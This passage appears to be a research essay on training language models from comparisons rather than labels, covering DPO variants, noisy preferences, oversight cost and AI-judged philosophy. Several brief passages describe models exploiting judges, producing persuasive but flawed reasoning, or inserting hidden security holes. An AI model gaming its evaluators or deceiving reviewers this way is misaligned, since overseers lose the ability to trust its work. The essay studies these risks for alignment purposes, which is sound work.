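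The historian would also supply the same A whether the model always blamed Carthage or never did. Comparisons usually start from answers the policy itself wrote, so they cover the mistakes it makes. This helps because training on a correct label does not always remove a mistake. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) looked for multiple-choice questions that a model answered wrongly with high confidence before fine-tuning. These errors tended to persist despite the labels and made training slow or unstable. The researchers' remedy was to train the model on more text about the disputed facts first. A comparison directly lowers the probability of such an error, provided that the model writes it and the judge rejects it.

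### How much a verdict tells the model

A judge who picks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin. A label that picks one correct option out of k supplies up to log₂ k bits, which is 2 bits for four options and about 8.4 for 345. A predictable verdict supplies less. If 99 judges in 100 would reject the same answer, the next judge's verdict supplies 0.08 bits on average. A much-worse flag has three outcomes and could supply up to 1.58 bits. But if the judge leaves 70 per cent of pairs unranked and the developer discards them, each pair shown supplies at most 0.3 bits on average about which answer is better.

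Finding the best of k options takes more comparisons than you would expect from these figures. Each comparison eliminates only one option, so the judge has to make k − 1 comparisons. For 345 options, that is 344 comparisons for a label that carries 8.4 bits.

Yona, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Label Comparisons*, asked whether comparisons can make up for this drawback. They first gave the learner every possible comparison for every example, which amounts to a full ranking of the options. A ranking contains more information than a label, which is only the top-ranked option, but they proved that in the worst case it does not reduce the number of examples needed. In their proof, each example is a point on a line, each of the k options has a centre on that line, and the correct label is the option with the nearest centre. To bring the error rate down to ε, the learner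 needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to k/ε, whether it gets labels or full rankings. Rankings don't improve on this rate because the learner only has to find the boundaries between labels, and the labels of examples close to a boundary already show where it is. The proof covers only this one-dimensional case. Yona and colleagues expect a similar result for certain kinds of data in higher dimensions, but have not proved it.

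Comparisons help when the learner can choose what to ask. If the options lie on a line, each has at most two neighbours, so the learner can limit its questions to neighbouring options. The number of comparisons then grows roughly in proportion to the number of options, k, whereas a learner that works out each label through a tournament needs roughly k². Yona and colleagues also found a saving on drawings in 345 categories from the game *Quick, Draw!*, using a simple model as the judge, but the saving shrank when more categories bordered on one another. The useful questions in this scheme are about nearly tied options. A judge who responds only when one answer is much worse would leave most of those pairs unranked, and much of the saving would disappear.

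A written answer contains far more information than a choice from a list. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article about a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, estimates that supervised learning supplies bits in proportion to the number of tokens, while reinforcement learning with one reward per answer supplies a fixed number of bits per answer, regardless of length. When answers run to thousands of tokens, that is about a thousand times less information per token. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, that supplied about 320,000 bits, and an add-on with 3 million parameters learned as well as the full model. The rewards recorded whether an answer was correct, but a verdict between two answers supplies just as little information.

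The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of such training puzzling for this reason. One likely explanation is that most of the information in a supplied answer is about its wording. A model trained on a historian's paragraph about the armies also learns the historian's sentence length and favourite adjectives. A verdict between A and C contains very little information, but all of it is about which answer the judge thinks is better.

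### A score has no zero

Labels and comparisons also make different kinds of claim. A label asserts that an answer is correct. A comparison places two answers relative to each other, and the Bradley–Terry formula shows why no number of comparisons can turn this into an assertion of truth. Add any constant c to the score of every answer to one question. The probability of preferring A becomes

exp(r(A) + c) / (exp(r(A) + c) + exp(r(C) + c)) = exp(c) × exp(r(A)) / (exp(c) × (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(C))))

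and exp(c) cancels, leaving the original probability. The constant may also differ from one question to the next, so an answer with a score of 5 may be worse than an answer to another question with a score of 2. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises developers to test a reward model on fresh comparisons and on the behaviour it produces, instead of reading its raw score as a measure of quality.

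Comparisons rank answers against each other but set no fixed point for what counts as good. This is a problem when a developer wants to know whether the best available answer is good enough to show anyone, because a judge could prefer one of two answers even if both were false.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) gives the scores a zero point by letting judges reject every answer. This "outside option" scores 0, and an answer's score is the natural logarithm of the odds that judges choose it over taking nothing. If 75 in 100 judges would take the answer, its score is log(75/25), or 1.1. If only 20 would, its score is −1.4, and the minus sign marks it as unacceptable. To get that sign, the developer has to ask about the answer on its own merits, which is close to asking for a label, although most judges may accept an answer that isn't true.

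Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a further difficulty, because it scores each answer by how far its probability has moved from the starting model's. Suppose the starting model writes C 30 per cent of the time and A only 0.1 per cent, and training raises A to 1 per cent and lowers C to 15 per cent. With β at 0.5, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.202, yet the model still writes C fifteen times as often as A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO can leave a model favouring the rejected answer in this way. This can happen when the ideal policy under the penalised objective would also favour the rejected answer, which they say is common in practice. They propose adding constraints to the objective to prevent it. Supervised fine-tuning on A would keep raising A's probability, since its push on A hardly weakens while A is still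 at 1 per cent.

### When the model is better than its examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers it is given, so whoever writes those answers sets the standard. The blog post *SFT is bad RL* describes it as reinforcement learning in which every supplied answer gets the full reward of 1, even if the model could have written a better one.

A judge only has to compare answers, not write them. Yona and colleagues give the example of summarising *Snow White*. Someone writing a summary will probably not produce the best one possible, but most people would easily see that "A story about an evil step-mother" is worse than a summary that also mentions the girl, the forest and the dwarfs. If the policy writes ten summaries and a judge can reliably pick the best, training can teach the policy to write better summaries than the judge could. This requires the policy to write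 a good summary now and then, and the judge to recognise it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that people may prefer an answer because it is longer, or because it sounds confident even when it is wrong.

Comparisons can also hold a model back if it didn't write the answers being compared. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, imagine pairs in which the winner deserves 8 out of 10 and the loser 6, and a model whose answers usually deserve 9. The verdict is correct, but making the winner more likely would make the model worse. DPO may do this, because it only requires the winner to become more likely relative to the loser. In the table below, the model initially writes an answer worth 9 in 85 per cent of cases, the winner in 10 per cent and the loser in 5 per cent. The last three rows show different ways to quadruple the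 ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, with β at 0.5.

| | Writes a 9 | Writes the 8 | Writes the 6 | Average quality | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | 10% | 5% | 8.75 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Winner up, loser down | 77.5% | 20% | 2.5% | 8.73 | 0.405 | −0.172 | −0.081 |
| Both up | 10% | 80% | 10% | 7.90 | 0.405 | −0.153 | 0.072 |
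| Both down | 94.4% | 5% | 0.6% | 8.93 | 0.405 | −0.153 | −0.252 |

DPO has the same loss in all three cases, although only the last improves the model. The remedy of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues is to specify which way each answer should move. If r(w) and r(l) are the DPO scores of the winner and the loser, their two losses are

APO-zero loss = −σ(r(w)) + σ(r(l))

APO-down loss = σ(r(w)) − σ(r(w) − r(l))

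APO-zero rewards making the winner more likely and the loser less likely, which is right when the winners are better than what the model writes. APO-down makes both less likely, the loser by more, and is meant for a model that already writes better answers than the winners. In the table, APO-down gives the lowest loss to the only outcome that raises the average. But someone has to decide which version to use, and the comparison doesn't record whether the model is already better than both answers.

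D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first set, the answers came from other models, and GPT-4-turbo or an earlier judge had picked the winner. In the second, Llama wrote both answers and GPT-4-turbo judged them. In the third, which the researchers call contrastive revisions, the loser was Llama's own answer and the winner was GPT-4-turbo's light edit of it. One edit corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three. In the fourth, GPT-4-turbo wrote the winner from scratch. The figures are changes in percentage points from Llama's starting score of 41.45 per cent on MixEval-Hard, a set of hard questions with known answers.

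| Pairs | Supervised fine-tuning on the winner | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers | −1.95 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| The model's own answers | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Light revisions | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Winner written from scratch | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The first row is close to a direct test of the ceiling. About 80 per cent of those winners came from models weaker than the one in training. Copying them lowered the model's score, while learning from the comparison between the same answers raised it. On a later version of the benchmark, however, copying them raised the score by 2.85 points, the smallest gain of the four methods. DPO gained 4.30 points, and APO-down gained the most, at 4.80.

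Light revisions gave the best result in the table, closing 45 per cent of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. That figure is for the best of 18 checkpoints, which the researchers picked using the benchmark itself. The average gain across the checkpoints was 2.93 points.

In the bottom row, where GPT-4-turbo wrote the winner from scratch, plain fine-tuning on its answers worked best and every comparison method made the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that comparison training teaches the model any difference between the two answers, including differences unrelated to quality. These winners shared about 24 per cent of their tokens with the losers, compared with 43 per cent for the revisions. Much-worse flags could have the same problem, because answers that are far apart in quality often differ in many other ways. Sun and colleagues got good results from widely separated answers, but the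 same policy wrote both answers in each pair, and they used the reward models only to select answers.

### What a mistake costs

Training on answers labelled as true teaches a model to reproduce the wrong labels too. If a fifth of the labels for the Roman question were C and the rest A, a model that fitted them perfectly would write C a fifth of the time. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as the labels get worse. They had a 27-billion-parameter model write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, and then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated the answers for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five grades. A mildly wrong trivia answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

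After fine-tuning on one grade of error, the model made errors of about the same severity on new questions about the same subject. The damage also spread to unrelated questions, where the researchers counted misaligned answers, meaning harmful behaviour of a kind absent from the training data. In the models trained on arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent with the mildest errors to over 60 per cent with the worst, with little loss of general ability. The models still gave the correct answers higher probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so they had not simply forgotten the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from training a model to assert what it does not believe. They also trained models on single false facts about recent events, and for 11 of the 12 facts, embedding the fact in a coherent story produced less misalignment than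 instructing the model to assert it.

The gross errors did the most damage, and a much-worse flag should catch them, so even a developer who trains on labels might use flags to find and repair the worst labels. The experiments do not show that comparisons are safer, because they all used supervised fine-tuning and none tested DPO.

Wrong labels can also do little harm. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that worked solutions written by a model could improve a smaller model's reasoning more than correct solutions written by people, even when the model's solutions ended in a wrong answer. Model-written data with 25 per cent thoroughly flawed solutions mixed in still improved reasoning about as much as the human-written solutions did. Style seems to have mattered, since the model's solutions were closer to what the smaller model would have written itself.

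A wrong comparison has a different effect, because it moves two scores relative to each other and other verdicts can move them back. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, give the formula for random errors. If a share p of judges prefer A and a share η of the records are flipped, A wins in

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

of the records. With p at 0.95 and no errors, A leads C by 2.94. If a fifth of the records are wrong, A still wins 77 per cent of them and its lead shrinks to 1.21. With two fifths wrong the lead is 0.36, and C overtakes A only when more than half are wrong. Suppose the policy starts with odds of 4:3 for A against C and β is 0.5. With a fifth of the records wrong, the best policy has odds of about 15:1. The model that copied its labels, a fifth of which were also wrong, has odds of only 4:1.

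This calculation assumes that the scores settle where they fit all the records best. During training, though, one wrong record can have a large effect. When A's score is 5.0 higher than C's, a correct record barely moves the scores, but a record that wrongly favours C pushes them with a strength of 0.993, almost 150 times as hard. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to errors when researchers flipped 10 to 30 per cent of the labels in a set of safety comparisons. Every method they tried got worse as more labels were flipped, although some declined much more slowly.

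Several methods therefore give less weight to records that seem mislabelled. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested one such method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 19,852 comparisons. With 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the labels flipped, the model's answers beat those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1 per cent of the time. The rise is probably noise, since more errors should not make a model better. Still, the method clearly tolerated random flips.

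Wang and colleagues change the loss so that the push fades when a record strongly contradicts the current scores. If the developer assumes that a fifth of the records are wrong, the push from the false record in the example above drops from 0.993 to 0.020. The push also fades when the record is right and the model is wrong. If the model scored C 5.0 points above A and a judge correctly preferred A, the new loss would produce almost no correction.

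## Why might comparisons suit questions whose right answer nobody can supply?

Random errors in the records do limited damage as long as most verdicts are right. When nobody can answer the question, that assumption needs justifying, because a judge who can't write the correct answer might not recognise it either. Most of the arguments for it are about comparisons in general, and they vary in how well they support the narrower question of whether one answer is much worse than another.

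### Ratings have no fixed scale

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 robot and Atari experiments, imagines being the rater. Scoring a single action feels very hard to him, because his impression of it depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. A historian might give answer A, about armies loyal to their generals, 8 out of 10 when the model's other answers have Carthage winning, but 5 once the others discuss land reform, because the historian now expects more. In a comparison, the historian judges both answers by the same expectations.

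Christiano adds that useful ratings must be both sensitive and consistent. Unless a slightly better answer gets a slightly higher score, training doesn't reward small improvements. But if the judge's scores for the same answer vary too much, small differences between scores are unreliable. If a judge's marks out of 100 for the same answer have a standard deviation of 5 points, an answer that is truly 2 points better than another will get the higher mark only 61 per cent of the time. To raise that to 95 per cent, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.9 points. Rounding every mark to the nearest ten would make the marks steadier, but four out of five 2-point improvements would then leave the mark unchanged.

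A much-worse flag, like the rounded marks, is steady because it ignores small differences, so it doesn't reward small improvements either. Christiano's argument therefore supports using comparisons instead of ratings, but not flags instead of ordinary comparisons.

He also considers two other solutions. An evaluator with unlimited time could study the system, list everything it might have done and rate the action against that list, but no real evaluator has the time. Alternatively, a critic could propose an alternative to each action, and the judge could mark the action down if the alternative was better. Comparing two answers from the same model is a simpler version of the second solution, because it doesn't require training a separate critic.

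### Errors that cancel

Christiano later argued that comparing two options directly may produce less error than estimating the value of each separately. One way to estimate what a cup of coffee does for Alice is to guess how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it, guess again assuming she doesn't, and subtract. Each guess depends on her health, her job and her marriage, and the errors in those guesses are much larger than any effect of the coffee. Someone who asks directly whether the coffee helps can ignore her marriage, because it is the same either way. Christiano hopes that the error in a comparison depends on how much the two options differ, and not on how good or bad they are overall.

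That hope can be read in more than one way, and the difference matters for flags. The table shows how often a judge picks the better answer under three assumptions about random error, using the same 100-point scale. In the first column of percentages, the judge rates each answer separately, and the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 5 points. In the second, the judge compares the answers directly, with an error of 1 point whatever the gap. In the third, the error is as large as the gap.

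| True gap | Separate ratings | Comparison, error fixed at 1 | Comparison, error equal to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 69% | 84% |
| 1 | 56% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 66% | 99.9% | 84% |
| 10 | 92% | almost 100% | 84% |

If a judge's errors shrink in exact proportion as the gap between two answers narrows, the judge is as reliable on close pairs as on distant ones, and asking only about large differences gains nothing. A much-worse flag helps only if some of the error stays the same size as the gap grows, as in the middle column. In the robot study *DAPPER*, people's choices fell between these two cases. People were already fairly reliable when comparing very similar behaviours, and more reliable when the behaviours differed.

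A judge's errors cancel in a comparison only if they affect both answers equally. The judge's mood probably does, but a preference for confident prose doesn't if only one answer is confident. A false belief about the subject also doesn't cancel if only one answer agrees with it.

### When verdicts contradict each other

Judges can also disagree in ways that no set of scores can represent. The Roman question could have a fourth answer, D, that the gap between rich and poor had grown too wide. Three historians all put C, the Carthaginian conquest, last. From best to worst, one ranks the other answers A, B, D, another B, D, A, and the third D, A, B. Each historian is consistent, but by two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to D, and D to A. Scores that fit those majorities would have to put A above B, B above D, and D above A, which is impossible.

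Christiano suggests treating the problem as a game between two copies of the model. Each copy proposes an answer, the judge compares them, and the winner gains a point while the loser loses one. Training adjusts the model to do better against answers drawn from its current version. If the judge's verdicts came from consistent scores, and the points awarded equalled the difference between the two answers' scores, this would be the same as maximising the score. The game also makes sense when the judge's verdicts are circular, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

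| Answer proposed | Against A | Against B | Against D | Against C | Average against an equal mix of A, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| D | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A copy that always wrote A would lose to one that always wrote D, which would lose to one that always wrote B. The only policy that no other policy beats on average writes A, B and D each a third of the time and never writes C. Game theorists call this the minimax equilibrium.

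*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that an equilibrium in which the model always gives the same answer exists only if that answer beats every other. For example, an answer explaining how poverty bound soldiers to their generals, and how the generals then broke the old customs, might beat A, B and D, and the equilibrium policy would then always give that answer. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a more general result for answers that divide into groups, where every answer in the top group beats every answer below it. If the payoffs meet a certain condition, the equilibrium uses only answers from the top group, even if the verdicts within that group are circular.

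Christiano says the guarantee rules out any answer that another option "reliably outperforms". For example, D beats A, but A does better than D against B, so D isn't a reliable improvement on A. Every other answer is a reliable improvement on C. He thinks the guarantee is basically enough to make him happy with an AI's behaviour, even if the judge reports only which answer is better, not by how much.

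The guarantee concerns the judge's verdicts, not whether the answers are true. If the historians had all learned from the faulty schoolbook, C would beat A, B and D, and the equilibrium policy would write C every time. The guarantee also covers only the answers the model can produce. If those are two false stories about the Republic, the model will end up giving the one that judges dislike less.

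Training is also not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. Christiano claims only that if it settles, it settles there. If the model currently writes A half the time and B and D a quarter each, D earns 0.25 points on average, A earns 0 and B loses 0.25, so training makes D more common. Once D is common enough, B starts to win, then A again, and the model may keep cycling. But C loses to all three, so training keeps making C rarer even if the balance between the others never settles.

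A much-worse flag fits into this game because Christiano allows verdicts of −1, 0 and +1. If the judge flags only C, then A, B and D all draw with each other. The circle disappears, and any mix that leaves out C is an equilibrium. With a consistent judge and a fixed threshold, the policy may use any answer that is not much worse than the best one it can write. If its possible answers have qualities of 9, 7 and 5 and the threshold is 3, it can write 9s and 7s in any proportion, but no 5s. Ordinary comparisons would rule out the 7s too. If A and B were the only serious answers, ordinary comparisons would rule out B even if only 51 historians in 100 favoured A.

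Standard reward-model training does not aim for this equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) relies on earlier work showing that such training behaves like ranking answers by their average win rate, and points out that this can overrule a majority. If three historians rank the answers A, B, D and two rank them B, D, A, then A beats each of the others by three votes to two. But B wins 40 per cent of the votes against A and all of the votes against D, an average of 70 per cent, while A averages 60. If judges compare all the pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model puts B about 0.3 ahead of A. With β at 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of B against A by about 20, although A would come out ahead if D were removed.

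So which serious answer wins can depend on whether training uses the game or the usual reward model, but C comes last under both.

### Agreeing on what is bad

Another argument is that people who disagree about the best answer can still agree about which answers are much worse. If 40 per cent of historians favour A, 30 per cent B and 30 per cent D, two of them chosen at random will name the same best answer only 34 per cent of the time, but both will reject C. A developer can therefore get near unanimity from these historians by asking about gross errors instead of the best answer.

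Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, make the related claim that, in philosophy, arguments are less contentious to judge than conclusions. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever produces the most good overall, can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of good is irrelevant if the theory's defender is discussing only finite cases.

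This works less well when each side thinks the other's answer is a blunder. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, a sleeper is woken once or twice, depending on a coin toss. She remembers no earlier waking and must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Some philosophers say a half and others a third. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, claims to know that the answer is a third. A judge that sure of the answer might flag "a half" as much worse, and an equally sure opponent would flag "a third". The flags would then repeat the disagreement they were meant to avoid, with every verdict recorded as a strong one.

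The same post suggests having philosophers grade an AI's reasoning rather than whether they agree with its conclusion. A philosopher who believes the answer is a third could then leave two careful arguments unranked and flag one that got the rules of the puzzle wrong. This is only a partial remedy because, as Bentham's Bulldog concedes, a sufficiently wrong conclusion is itself evidence of bad reasoning. A judge who is certain of the answer will be tempted to use that exception often.

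Agreement among the judges makes the training signal less noisy, but it is evidence of truth only if they had some way of finding the truth and did not copy one another.

### What an hour of judging buys

Scalable oversight means finding ways to tell whether an AI's actions are good even when the AI is very capable. Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that questions nobody can answer at all are not the most important case. He expects that, given enough time, people could understand most individual actions of the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, because those systems won't be that much smarter than humans. But the systems will take far too many actions for anyone to spend that long on each. A developer has to decide how much human time to spend per action, and that decision determines which problems people will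 notice.

For example, when an AI fixes a bug in a large program, a reviewer has to judge how good the fix is and whether the AI slipped in a security hole. Shlegeris says in the discussion below his post that the reviewer need not know the best possible fix, only enough to tell how good this one is. On this view, an oversight method is worth having if it gives better judgements for the same money, whether or not it works on questions beyond human understanding.

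Asking whether one answer is much worse than another could yield more information per hour of an expert's time than asking which is better. The figures in this example are invented, but they show what the result depends on. A developer has 60 hours of an expert's time. If deciding which of two close answers is better takes 20 minutes, and the expert is right 70 per cent of the time, the developer gets 180 verdicts. Each supplies about 0.12 bits of information about which answer is really better, provided the developer could not have predicted it, for a total of about 21 bits. If deciding whether one answer is much worse takes 4 minutes, the expert can look at 900 pairs. If the expert flags 30 per cent of them and is right in 97 per cent of those cases, the developer gets 270 flags at about 0.81 bits each, or roughly 220 bits, ten times as much.

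The advantage shrinks as the model improves. Once the expert flags fewer than about 3 per cent of pairs, the slower question yields more information. Flags also reveal only large differences between answers.

The case for comparisons also assumes that they save time. A false date is quick to spot, but deciding whether a program hides a security hole could take days, and the judge may have to finish the whole review before knowing that one program is much worse. For work like that, Shlegeris raises the possibility that if larger models learn more from each example, the best plan may be to collect far fewer judgements and put much more effort into each. His argument supports asking whichever question gives the most signal for the effort, and for some tasks that will be a slow and detailed one.

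### Is checking easier than answering?

Most of these arguments rest on the belief that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who worked with Christiano on the 2017 experiments, defended this belief in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Finding a bug in a program is hard, but a person can easily check the bug if another model points to the line and gives an input that makes the program fail. Reviewing a paper is quicker than writing it, and most people can tell that an app is useful without being able to build it.

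Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, since a program that prints one word will do. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

A judge who can't tell whether a program stops can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. A defender can therefore argue that judges rarely have to deal with arbitrary examples, but this assumes an honest supplier. Training rewards whatever the judge approves of, so it tends to produce programs that look as if they obviously stop but don't. Reviewing a paper seems easy partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake.

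Much of this disagreement is about two different tasks. It is usually easy to confirm a flaw that someone has pointed out, but much harder to confirm that a piece of work has none, because the judge has to rule out every place where one might be. Flagging an answer as much worse requires only the easier task. A judge who flags C can point to the year 146 BC without certifying that A is free of error. This is an advantage over labelling A as correct, which requires the harder check, or at least implies that someone has done it.

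The advantage disappears if anyone assumes an answer is safe because the model flagged no flaws in it. A model that points out flaws for the judge to confirm will help remove them, but when it stops, the judge can't tell whether the work is sound or still has flaws that neither of them can detect.

### Training for philosophical competence

Philosophy is the hardest test for this approach, because its questions may never get an agreed answer. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith groups it with futurism and some political debate as fields where people have to rely on "just thinking about it". He says humanity has a much weaker record of reaching consensus and making clear progress in those fields than in the sciences.

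One objection is that training on human verdicts makes an AI's philosophy more plausible, but not necessarily more true. People who start out confused can come to find very different philosophies convincing, depending on where they began. Analytic, continental and non-Western traditions have each satisfied generations of intelligent readers, and where they contradict each other they cannot all be right. A model trained to satisfy one of these audiences would probably end up with that audience's philosophy. The audience's approval would also become less informative. When a careful reader finds an argument sound, that is normally some evidence that it is, but the evidence is much weaker if the model has been trained extensively to produce arguments such readers find sound.

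Critics who take this view would rather make a model competent some other way and use human judgement only to catch errors. For example, they might train it in settings where good philosophy helps achieve something else, though nobody has a clear idea of what such a setting would be. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, discussed whether a more demanding condition applies, namely that people must solve "metaphilosophy", the problem of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, before they can trust an AI's answers.

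A fair reply to the objection is that human philosophers also keep the ideas that seem good to them and drop the rest, so some selection for plausibility is unavoidable. Training is unusual because the model searching for ideas is more capable than the person judging them and could fool that person, whereas a philosopher does both jobs. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* accepts that models may learn to "make one's reasoning appear reasonable to humans". It expresses the hope that truth-seeking will carry over to much harder tasks if the models begin as roughly earnest workers and stay that way. Developers would then be no worse off than if people did the research, but this depends on an earnestness that the critics doubt training can preserve.

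Flagging only answers that are much worse would reduce the pressure on a model to be persuasive without removing it. Training on every slight preference rewards each small gain in persuasiveness, while training on flags stops rewarding these gains once all the model's answers seem respectable. The drawback is that the model then keeps whatever philosophical leanings it had before, including any bad but respectable theory it learned from its training data.

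Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that humans seem to know things they cannot verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and wasn't created five minutes ago with signs of age. Evolution selected people for having children and produced philosophical ability only as a by-product, while developers could aim for that ability directly. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so AIs could work on it quickly, and they could help design better training methods.

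Of the methods in the post, the "escalating ladder" depends most on judging. Recognizing that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, was doing very good philosophy is easier than matching him. Human philosophers could therefore grade AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. Each grader would judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether it agreed with the conclusions.

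The ladder fails if judges at some level can no longer recognise work better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a bit surprising for that ability to stop abruptly. The ladder could also fail with excellent judges. Perhaps the ideal Kantian, who judges acts by principles and duties, is as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, in which case more skill would never decide between them. Bentham's Bulldog grants this possibility and proposes checking whether different AIs reach the same conclusions, but also predicts that AIs will pick up many human intuitions from human writing. If they learn from the same writing, they could agree because they picked up the same mistakes.

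Flagging much worse answers would probably help most while some of the philosophy is still plainly bad. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model fine-tuned on expert ratings improved mainly at spotting weak critiques, and predicts that models trained to score well with such a judge would find ways to exploit it. As the arguments improved, a judge would often face two excellent ones and flag neither, so progress would stall unless someone asked which was better. AI judges may not be ready to answer that. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues' *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026) gave the best model a score of 73.6 and estimated the scale's practical ceiling at about 91.

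More effort at each rung may not be enough either. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) had language models repeatedly define a concept, look for counterexamples and repair the definition. People and models largely agreed on which counterexamples were good, as the ladder requires. But after many rounds the definitions were longer and not necessarily better. No new generation of models was trained between rounds, so this is only indirect evidence about the ladder, but it does show that a process can keep finding and fixing faults without getting closer to a good answer.

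Bentham's Bulldog most favours a plan, credited in the post to the researcher Carl Shulman, that doesn't require anyone to judge philosophy. Developers would build several very capable AIs with different habits of reasoning, such as how much they trust intuitions or how strongly they prefer simple theories. They would test the AIs on mathematics, science and forecasting, where answers can be checked, and put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. This removes the incentive to sound plausible to philosophers. But the plan assumes that habits that work well in checkable subjects also work well in philosophy, and Bentham's Bulldog admits that ethics may instead depend on starting with the right intuitions.

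Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that sufficiently advanced AIs will probably become capable of good philosophy by default, and that the bigger worry is whether they will be disposed to do it. If he is right, the judge only has to make careless or flattering arguments earn less reward than the careful ones the model can already write. Flagging an answer as much worse than another can do that whenever the carelessness is visible.

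## Do judges recognise a much worse answer more reliably than they can mark a single one?

Experiments in which judges score, compare or grade answers can measure how often they notice a fault. The results for large differences in quality matter most when judges are asked to flag much worse answers.

### Ages, circles and spelling mistakes

Thurstone did not test whether people compare more accurately than they score. They could if they make different errors in the two formats. If the errors are the same, marks out of 100 seem to contain everything that comparisons do, because anyone can subtract one mark from another to see which item scored higher.

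Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 workers on each. Some workers gave every item a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The rest saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number. The researchers turned the first group's numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. The table gives the figures from a later version of the paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). Search results and taglines have no right answers, so the error for those tasks is the share of judgements on which workers disagreed.

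| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
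| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was clearly more accurate for circles and piano notes, where people perceive the difference directly. For spelling mistakes and taglines, each method was ahead on one task by only two points, which means little with about 50 workers in each group. Judging a tagline is probably the closest of these tasks to judging a chatbot's answer, so the results are only weak evidence that people compare answers better than they mark them. The results in the 2014 version favoured comparing more, with a scoring error for distances of 46 per cent instead of 20 and comparing slightly ahead on taglines.

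Workers who compared also finished sooner, although part of the saving may come from giving fewer answers, since each comparison covers two items.

A comparison gives less detail than a score, so it might be less useful even if judges make it more accurately. Shah and colleagues tested this on three tasks by estimating the true values from five workers' answers at a time. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 from comparisons and 0.508 from scores, and for spelling the two formats were about equal. They therefore advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the errors, but nobody has such items when the target is hard to label.

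### Two verdicts on the same chatbot answers

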